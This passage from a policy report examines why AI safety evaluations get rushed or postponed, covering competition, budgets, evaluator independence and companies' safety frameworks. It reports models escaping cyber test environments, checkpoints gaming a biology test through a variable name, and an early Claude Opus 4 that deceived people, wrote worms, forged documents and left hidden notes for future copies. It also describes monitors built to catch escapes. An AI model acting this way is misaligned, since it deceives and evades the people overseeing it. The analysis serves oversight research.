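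Competition may explain why OpenAI didn't choose a later date. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, though people inside a company can be wrong about why its leaders are in a hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper on the record that the companies were "all in a rush", City AM reports. His remark fits this explanation but doesn't identify any decision that a rival's launch brought forward. But competition doesn't explain every decision. In 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and it also delayed Astra.

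There is less evidence that revenue or planned stock listings lead developers to shorten or postpone evaluations, and without a documented case this remains a guess. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was criticising the company's priorities in general. None of the people quoted in the reports on GPT-4o and o3 said that a sales target or a listing had cut a test short. Either could, since every week of testing delays income from a new model, and executives don't like to move a launch they have promised investors. But a company that is about to sell shares also has more to lose from a public failure or a misleading statement about safety.

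Safety tests also compete with other work for staff and computing power. The chips that OpenAI used to attack Astra's safeguards could have trained another model or served customers. Fine-tuning tests need specially made data and outside experts, which may be why OpenAI reportedly ran them only on older models. The Financial Times' sources said that testers had fewer resources, but the published accounts don't show whether the company had none to spare or its leaders preferred to use them elsewhere.

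It probably also matters that safety teams report to the people who decide when to launch. With GPT-4o, the preparedness team had to negotiate its fallback plan with the leaders of the company that had set the launch date. With Astra, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Safety staff in that position can ask for more time but can't extend the testing themselves. The effect on any particular test is harder to establish. OpenAI's representative said that the preparedness team had the full support of top executives in 2024, and nobody knows whether an independent team would have insisted on more time.

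Frequent releases leave less time for each test. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, and 20 business days of outside testing would have taken up more than a third of that interval. OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 19 days after Astra, and saved time by carrying over some conclusions. It didn't test Luna separately for the most serious level of biological risk, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for the next level down. This shortcut is sensible for a cheaper, weaker model if the four tests rank models correctly, but OpenAI suspects that two of them have become too easy to tell strong models apart.

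A developer might also cut a test because it expects to learn little from it. OpenAI's employees expected GPT-4o to pass, although many were dismayed that the company treated the process as an afterthought. Doubts about a test are sometimes justified. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some checkpoints had used a variable name in the test's software to infer how many answers were correct. Astra got a perfect score on a hacking benchmark, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model had already seen old vulnerabilities.

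A manager who read those results could reasonably doubt whether another week of testing would help. But OpenAI responded by writing new tests, and in the public accounts neither the company nor its critics give this doubt as a reason for shortening a test. Apollo's results on Astra were hard to interpret partly because Apollo had so little time, so shortening the next test because the last one was inconclusive could make the next results inconclusive too.

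Developers sometimes postpone a test because it is too dangerous to run. After disclosing on 30 July 2026 that its models had committed breaches of their own, Anthropic said publicly that it had stopped testing its technology on cybersecurity problems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. This is the best reason on the list for postponing an evaluation. A developer whose test environment fails to contain a model should fix the environment before testing further. But it should not launch the model without the test. If a model breaks out of its test, people should, if anything, know more about it before anyone uses it.

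### A game between two developers

Game theory studies how people behave when each person's best choice depends on what others do. Suppose developers A and B are about to release similar models, and each can test fully or rush. If both test, each earns 3, in a unit that covers profit and everything else the company values. If both rush, each earns 2, because neither gains a lead and both have a riskier product. If only one rushes, it takes the customers and earns 4, while the other earns 1. The numbers are made up, and the argument depends more on their order than on their size.

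| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Developer A doesn't need to know what developer B will do, because rushing earns A 1 more than testing either way. If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. The same is true for B, so both rush and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test doesn't change the outcome if there is no penalty for breaking it, since each developer would still gain 1 by doing so.

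A penalty for rushing changes the developers' choices only if the expected penalty, which is its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is large enough. If the penalty is 5 and a developer that rushes has a 10% chance of paying it, the expected penalty is 0.5. Rushing against a rival that tests is then worth 3.5, still more than the 3 from testing, and both developers rush as before. If the chance is 30%, the expected penalty is 1.5. Rushing is then worth 2.5 against a rival that tests, less than the 3 from testing, and 0.5 against a rival that rushes, less than the 1 from testing. Testing is now the better choice whatever the other developer does.

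Developers stop rushing when the expected penalty reaches 1, because they never gain more than 1 by rushing. A large fine that nobody expects to pay therefore has no effect, while a smaller one that regulators impose reliably can be enough to deter them.

The penalty has to apply to both developers. If a law covers A but not B, A will test and B will rush. B then gets 4 and A gets 1, which is worse for A than the 2 it gets with no law. A therefore has good reason to oppose a rule that binds only itself, and it isn't hypocritical for A to support the same rule for everyone, which would give it 3.

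The developers might also both keep testing without a penalty if they expect to face the same choice with each new model. Suppose that each tests until one of them rushes, after which both rush in every round. Let w be the weight a company gives to the next round relative to the current one. Testing forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, or 3/(1 − w). Rushing now is worth 4 in this round and 2 in every later one, or 4 + 2w/(1 − w). Testing is at least as good as rushing when w is one half or more.

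A company that plans years ahead could easily meet that condition, but one that expects the next model to decide the whole contest might not, because later rounds matter little to it. Each developer also has to find out whether the other tested, which is hard when so many testing times are unpublished.

The game leaves out reputation and liability, which can act as penalties even where no law requires a test, because a developer that releases a harmful model may lose customers or lose a lawsuit. If a company expects those losses to exceed what it gains by rushing, it will test voluntarily, which may partly explain why OpenAI delayed Astra. The game also has only two choices, while real developers decide whether to test for three days or ten, or whether to use one evaluator or four. Finally, the time lost to testing is fixed in the game. In practice, a developer that prepared earlier would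 lose less time and so gain less by rushing, which means a smaller penalty would be enough to make it test.

The most serious omission is the public, since the payoffs cover only developers A and B. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on people who had no say in the launch. Even the outcome that is best for both developers could therefore involve less testing than everyone else would choose.

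### The case for early release and iteration

Some people defend speed on principle. Software companies tend to release a product early, see what goes wrong and improve it, which often works well. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for treating safety practices the same way. This is easy to confuse with an argument for selling untested models, which he is not making.

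Karnofsky compares AI with older industries. Nuclear plant assessors can concentrate on a limited set of accidents that might damage the reactor core, and drug trials measure predefined health effects. AI could in principle do almost anything a human mind can, so its risks are broader and much vaguer. To judge whether a model could help with a biological weapon, an assessor would want to know which kinds of attackers it would help, with which weapons, at which stage of the work, and by how much. When Karnofsky wrote, there were no past incidents to study and no models that clearly posed the danger. Solid answers might take decades, and might come only after dangerous models existed.

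Karnofsky disagrees both with people who want to halt AI development until risk management matures and with people who want to put off regulation until then. He wants companies to publish rough commitments, try them, and revise them as problems appear, and he accepts that these commitments will often lack a full justification. He thinks critics should worry less about that and more about how often a company revises its framework and whether it ever resolves the questions it has listed as open.

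Applied to evaluations, this is an argument for running an imperfect test now rather than skipping it because the science is immature, since a company can't improve a test it never runs.

A bolder argument is that developers learn things from releasing a model that no laboratory test would have taught them. OpenAI's own tests offer some support, since two of them depended on people having used earlier models. OpenAI built one set of safety tests from real conversations in which earlier models had responded badly. To predict how Astra would behave as a coding assistant, it replayed more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Delay also withholds a model's benefits. OpenAI argues that defenders need advanced models to find and repair security flaws before attackers exploit them. The company profits from selling those models, but the point is sound, and it applies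 equally to medicine or any other field where a better tool would help people.

Iteration can't undo some harms. It works when the first failure is small, someone notices it, and the developer can correct it in time. A bad answer about tax may meet those conditions, but if a model gives someone a recipe for a pathogen, the developer can tighten the filter afterwards but can't take the recipe back. Nor can a developer recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Monitoring after release also has limits. The system that monitors Astra for misbehaviour runs alongside the model's work, and OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. Karnofsky similarly concedes that the risks may already be significant by the time good evidence about them exists.

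Developers can get some of the benefit of early use by widening access in stages. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, nearly 200 early-access partners tried the model and sent feedback. OpenAI also offered Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a limited set of organisations first, and it launched GPT-4o on time but held back some features for further safety work. A staged release exposes fewer people to undiscovered faults and lets a company keep a launch date for the safer parts of a product while testers finish with the rest. But early users only find the faults they run into. They are unlikely to try to build a pathogen, so the developer still needs biologists to test whether the model would help someone do it, and must give them enough time.

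## Why do governments and outside evaluators fall behind?

Governments and private evaluators have far fewer people and much less money than the companies whose models they examine, and a generous timetable doesn't help if nobody is free to run the tests. They also have little control over when they receive a model or what they may publish about it. More money would ease the staff shortage, but it wouldn't give evaluators a right to see a model or to report what they find.

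### The American testing centre

In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described CAISI as a tiny division with a $10 million annual budget, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

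CAISI's budget has been flat for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. By its count, UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both budget comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, so they are consistent.

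CAISI has to compete for staff with the companies it tests. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to recruit them for short "tours of duty", and agreed that this would take more money. A bill before the House would give CAISI $20 million a year, about a quarter of its British counterpart's budget. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

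CAISI has also lost two directors in a year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, took over as acting director. Testing continued under Fall, but Raman probably has less time than a full-time director to negotiate with developers or argue for a bigger budget.

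The halt in publishing assessments has done more damage than the vacancy. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story, reported in June that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order on AI. CAISI kept testing models internally. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and AP found no change by November. Secret test results don't help a hospital or bank decide whether to use a model.

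According to Transformer, the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but don't credit CAISI with any. This could mean that UK AISI, which is better funded, finds more. But developers choose what goes into a system card, and CAISI may have reported problems that neither it nor the developer could make public.

### Closer to the White House

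In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

A reasonable argument for this, reported by AP, is that officials who work closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps funding. CAISI has lacked influence. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government restricted the model in June, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president made it among themselves. They might at least have listened to a tester who worked in the same building.

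Critics told AP that the White House might politicise the centre's work, and that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks treating model safety as a matter of national security encourages secrecy and draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Some of the president's advisers also want models released quickly. The Wall Street Journal reported that one of them, David Sacks, had warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. Testers who report to people with that view may find it hard to ask for another two weeks, as may safety staff at a company whose leaders have already chosen a launch date.

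But CAISI already had little independence. The White House removed one of its directors and stopped its reports while the centre still answered to the Commerce Department. An evaluator can also be close to political leaders and still publish. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of UK AISI, also advises the prime minister on AI, and her institute publishes much of its work. A duty to publish results by a fixed date, with any classified parts removed, would therefore probably protect CAISI's findings better than keeping its staff in a different building.

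### Too few evaluators, with too little bargaining power

Private evaluators can't easily fill the gap. Most researchers capable of evaluating advanced models work for the companies that build them, according to an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, and nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go into the private sector. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the companies do have most of the expertise, but a lack of talent isn't the main obstacle. In this view, METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and large auditors already have much of the necessary knowledge and would expand if somebody required independent evaluation and rewarded it.

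More money would probably help over several years, but it can't produce experienced testers in time for the next launch. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. An evaluator can't hire and train a virologist in that time, so it must either pay specialists to be available between launches or test only what its current staff understand.

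Evaluation also takes more people as models become able to do more. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology that call for experts in subjects ranging from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety. Agents are especially laborious to check because evaluators have to read transcripts as well as scores. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor pointed out to AP that an agent may book the right flight and still make a serious mistake in the process.

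Classified tests, such as the benchmarks under Executive Order 14409, add further delay because an evaluator needs staff with security clearances to run them or check the government's results. A clearance can take months, so an evaluator that applies for one when a model arrives will be too late.

Developers largely decide how evaluators may work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who has written laws on AI evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators admit they are careful because they want companies to let them back in, and she wondered what they avoid saying.

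An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still depend on its goodwill. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. In September Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They may therefore see more than earlier evaluators did, but Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest because it also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to other companies. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either firm's press release.

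Confidentiality terms like those in OpenAI's contracts slow evaluators as a group. If one evaluator finds that a test is broken or that a certain prompt reveals a hidden ability, it may be unable to tell the others, who then use part of their own limited testing time to learn the same thing. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organisation, wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work.

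Evaluators also need a developer's staff to answer questions. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to working with outside assessors. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. An evaluator with four days to test a model has little time to wait for a nervous engineer to ask a lawyer whether to reply.

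These accounts show that evaluators have reasons to be gentle with developers. None of them describes an evaluator softening a report, though that would be hard to detect from outside.

### A clearinghouse that would choose the evaluator

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors to developers, so that developers could not choose who tests them. The clearinghouse would set minimum standards for auditors and accredit those that met them. Participating developers would pay a fee to fund the audits and help new auditors enter the market.

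Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 for testing Heron and expects ten more jobs at the same fee from Heron's developer. If a harsh report lowers its chance of getting each of those jobs by 30 percentage points, the evaluator loses an expected $600,000, three times its fee for the test. Under the clearinghouse, the developer's displeasure would not affect future assignments, so that loss would disappear. The evaluator would have more reason to worry about losing its accreditation for careless work.

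Siegel Singh compares the present arrangement with bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds and could shop for the rating they wanted. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an analyst doubted that a package of loans deserved the top rating, the bank took its business to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, so accreditation alone would not have solved the problem. Assigning auditors is therefore the most important part of the clearinghouse proposal, because it would stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one.

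Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to pay, has endorsed pooled funding for evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reports. In 2025, Tech Policy Press published a plan for a fund that would select and pay assessors, many of which are small enough to become dependent on a single developer.

Because the fee is voluntary, a developer that expected a bad report could leave the scheme or never join. It would need a reason to stay, such as customers who insisted on an audit. Insurers might supply another, since they can't price catastrophic AI risks without assessments they trust, according to Fortune's commentary. Congress could make membership compulsory, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment just to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan, however, expects strong legal requirements to prevent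 testing for show. A law that specified access, time and publication would leave less room for doing the minimum.

Separating payment from selection also wouldn't give the chosen evaluator better access. In an open letter in September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. The clearinghouse would need terms like these in its rules.

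Politics could affect the clearinghouse too. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is partly why they want private auditors to do the testing under government oversight. But a White House that can stop CAISI from publishing could also pressure the officials who accredit and assign auditors. Assignments would be easier to defend if the clearinghouse drew qualified auditors by lot and published each result.

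### Why cyber tests stopped in the summer of 2026

After models broke out of cyber tests in the summer of 2026, even evaluators with enough staff and access had to wait. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July and later resumed them. It also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

Cyber tests are unusually hard to contain because the evaluator asks the model to break into computer systems. Testers normally give it an imitation network to attack, but a set-up mistake can leave a route to the internet. Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Evaluators can't rely on a model to notice the mistake and stop, so they have to block the route themselves and monitor what the model does.

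Anthropic built a monitor that scans a model's actions, ends the task if the model seems to be trying to escape, and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. OpenAI introduced a system that alerts its security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

During the halt, outsiders couldn't use those evaluations to measure the ability that had just caused the trouble. Evaluators fall further behind when development continues without them, so pausing some training at the same time limited the harm from the halt. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that such pauses were a good first step but the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

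The new controls may also make later tests less informative. If a monitor ends a run at the first sign of escape, the evaluator doesn't learn how far the model would have gone. A model without internet access may more easily recognise a test, and evaluators can't see how it would use online information. These drawbacks are acceptable when the alternative is an attack on a stranger's computer, but evaluators will need more runs and better imitations of the internet to compensate.

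The incidents also created extra work. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR for an outside review of what had happened. Evaluators with so few staff can't investigate past incidents without taking time away from evaluating new models.

### Postponed laws in Europe and Colorado

Legislators have also put off duties to assess AI systems. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Providers must assess these systems against the requirements before putting them on the market, and in most cases they may do the assessment themselves. These duties depend on how people use a system and are separate from the Act's rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.

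The main high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts, it delayed the duties by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The European Commission said it proposed the delay because technical standards weren't ready and several member states had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The standards would tell companies how to meet requirements such as the Act's "appropriate" level of accuracy. Companies also complained about cost, since a firm that designed its own assessment in 2026 might have to redo it once the standards appeared.

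Critics, including digital-rights groups, answered that people are already subject to these systems' decisions and would go longer without protection. They also objected that a delay rewards the companies and governments that prepared least. Without standards, assessments are harder to design and compare, but a company can still check whether its hiring software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. The EU could have required basic checks like this on the original date and postponed only the parts that depended on the standards.

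The delay also has a lasting effect because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring system that a company starts selling in early 2027 may therefore avoid an assessment that the old timetable would have required, even after the duties begin in December 2027.

Colorado's lawmakers, by contrast, postponed their AI Act because they couldn't agree on how to change it. The law, passed in 2024, required organisations using AI systems for important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to assess the systems' impact. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but at a special session in August 2025 legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026. That gave them the whole regular 2026 session to rewrite the law before anyone had to comply. Companies couldn't know whether an assessment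 they had paid for before February would still count in June, so any that hadn't started had good reason to keep waiting.

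## Do a company's own promises and advisers bind it?

Where lawmakers have postponed or never passed a testing requirement, the developer's own published policy may be the only rule an evaluator can appeal to. These policies are often more detailed than the laws, but the company interprets its own policy and can change it at any time. Its advisers can usually only make recommendations. The main exception is a committee of OpenAI's board, which can stop a release. OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general that it will preserve this power.

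### From a test result to a release decision

In a frontier safety framework, a company picks a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets a threshold for each, which is the level of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Staff test major new models against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company is supposed to have the stronger safeguards in place before release, and sometimes before training continues.

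OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also promises safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group judges the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can approve or reject this advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

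OpenAI applied this system to GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still began the launch two days later. Crossing a threshold only raises the standard that safeguards must meet, and OpenAI's leadership had decided that Astra's safeguards met that standard.

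Under the policy that applied until February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision. The company has since built its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around risk reports, which estimate the danger from its models, and a "roadmap" of safety goals. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The trust can now ask for an outside review of a risk report, and it has to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These powers let the trust challenge the company's reasoning but not veto a launch.

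The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls the thresholds critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's own governance bodies review it before an external launch.

At all three companies, then, insiders judge both the danger and the safeguards, and the frameworks don't require them to adopt an outside evaluator's findings.

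### Clauses about rivals, and changes to the rules

All three frameworks also allow for less careful competitors. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. AINews reports that OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the industry norm. Google DeepMind's framework has fewer conditions. The company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic promises to keep its original commitments only if it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

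A clause of this kind is reasonable for a single company, because holding back a model protects few people if a rival already sells an equally dangerous one. But the least careful company could end up setting everyone's standard, since each of the others may relax its own in response. OpenAI's conditions limit this, because the public would at least learn of the change.

A company can also rewrite its framework for reasons unrelated to competitors. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a round of evaluations every three months. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, the company found that it had finished the latest round three days late. It responded by extending the interval to six months, explaining that the extra days had produced better tests. The extension was probably sensible, since a rushed test can miss what a model is able to do.

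A revision in May 2025 is harder to defend. Anthropic's policy required a higher standard of security, called ASL-3, for models above certain thresholds. On 14 May the company narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who tries to steal the model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic published the revision and described it as minor, but the rule hardly bound the company if it could change it about a week before the rule first applied.

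Companies now revise their policies quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the latest being version 3.4. Some revisions made the policy stricter, including the one that gave the trust its new powers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was preparing another version of its framework. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It was still writing the framework that would make this a rule. OpenAI may therefore be doing more than its published policy requires, but outsiders can't hold it to unfinished rules.

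### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed comparison of these policies. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

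They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies can appoint a senior risk officer or an internal auditor without any new science, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a risk officer's role in detail. The ceiling for analysing risks is much lower, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

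A low score in this comparison often means the promise is too vague to check. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable" without saying what that means, an evaluator can't show that the company has broken its promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

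The scores measure only what a company has written down, so a company that tests carefully but promises little will score badly. Stelling and colleagues marked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and other readers might have scored the same text differently. Anthropic's 34% applies to a policy it replaced two months later.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's old policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces this commitment to the policy's first version. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed the commitment, except where Anthropic has a substantial lead.

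The old pledge was less absolute than many people remember. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate this kind of policy and now works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and readers argued in the comments over what the company had promised. One cited an earlier essay saying that developers would delay a model "if needed" to get protections ready, and thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless other companies don't". But the same essay warned that voluntary commitments might restrain only the responsible companies.

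In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and responsible scaling officer, gave the company's main reason. Anthropic had hoped its unilateral commitments might lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had come. He argued that if Anthropic stopped training while others continued, it would lose the credibility to talk about the risks at all. Staying at the frontier also lets it do safety research on the most capable models.

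Karnofsky raised another problem, which matters more for evaluations. A strict promise to pause puts pressure on the people who judge whether a model has crossed the threshold to find that it falls just short, because their answer could halt the whole company. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. When a judgement is this uncertain, its consequences could easily sway the staff making it, even if they try to be fair.

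That is a good argument for having someone else make the judgement. An outside evaluator with no stake in the launch would feel less of that pressure, and Anthropic could have kept the pledge. Instead, it reduced the consequences of a bad result, which makes an honest assessment easier but also makes it less likely to change anything.

Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepted that Anthropic's reasoning made sense on its own terms. If a rival is willing to release an equally dangerous model, Anthropic's adds little danger. But he objected that the old policy had expressed a principle all developers should follow, that they shouldn't build what they can't confidently make safe. Anthropic now wrote that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, and he said "will not" would be more accurate.

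How much of the pledge remains depends on what counts as a substantial lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a lead of a few months doesn't count as substantial, the rest of the pledge may never apply.

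### Advisers who can only recommend, and a committee that can refuse

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for stronger protection or a delay, but the leaders it advises can refuse. The company can also reorganise its safety staff. In August 2026 it dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage. The tests may continue unchanged, but the team that negotiated a fallback plan for GPT-4o no longer exists.

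The Safety and Security Committee has more power. In 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent and have the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns, as Peters reported for The Verge. OpenAI could presumably have withdrawn that authority at the time. This became harder in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Because a non-profit controlled the business, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the change. OpenAI made a series of commitments to them in exchange for their agreement not to object.

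Under those undertakings, the committee belongs to the non-profit's board and can require safety measures, including halting a model's release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider its mission and not the shareholders' financial interests. If OpenAI abolished the committee or released a model against the committee's orders, an attorney general could probably sue the company.

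None of this requires the committee to use its power or specifies which tests OpenAI must run. An attorney general would have little ground for complaint if the committee allowed a launch after reading a thin report. Zico Kolter, the professor who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays until OpenAI had put protections in place. He declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the committee oversees safety decisions that the advisory group may have reviewed, so its main work still seems to be supervision.

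Outside advisers have no such authority, even when their advice is blunt. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Apollo found that the model deceived people so often when deception would help it that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, publicly or internally. The model had tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, though these efforts would probably have failed.

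Anthropic voluntarily published the advice in the model's system card. It attributed much of the behaviour to a fault in early versions, which followed harmful instructions in the system prompt too readily, and it trained the model further before release. Since the released version was different, Anthropic did not strictly go against Apollo's recommendation. But Apollo's published findings concern the early version, so the public had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own tests to know whether the fix had worked. If Anthropic had been bound to follow the advice, Apollo or an equally independent evaluator would have had to check the new version before launch.

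### Releases held back in 2026

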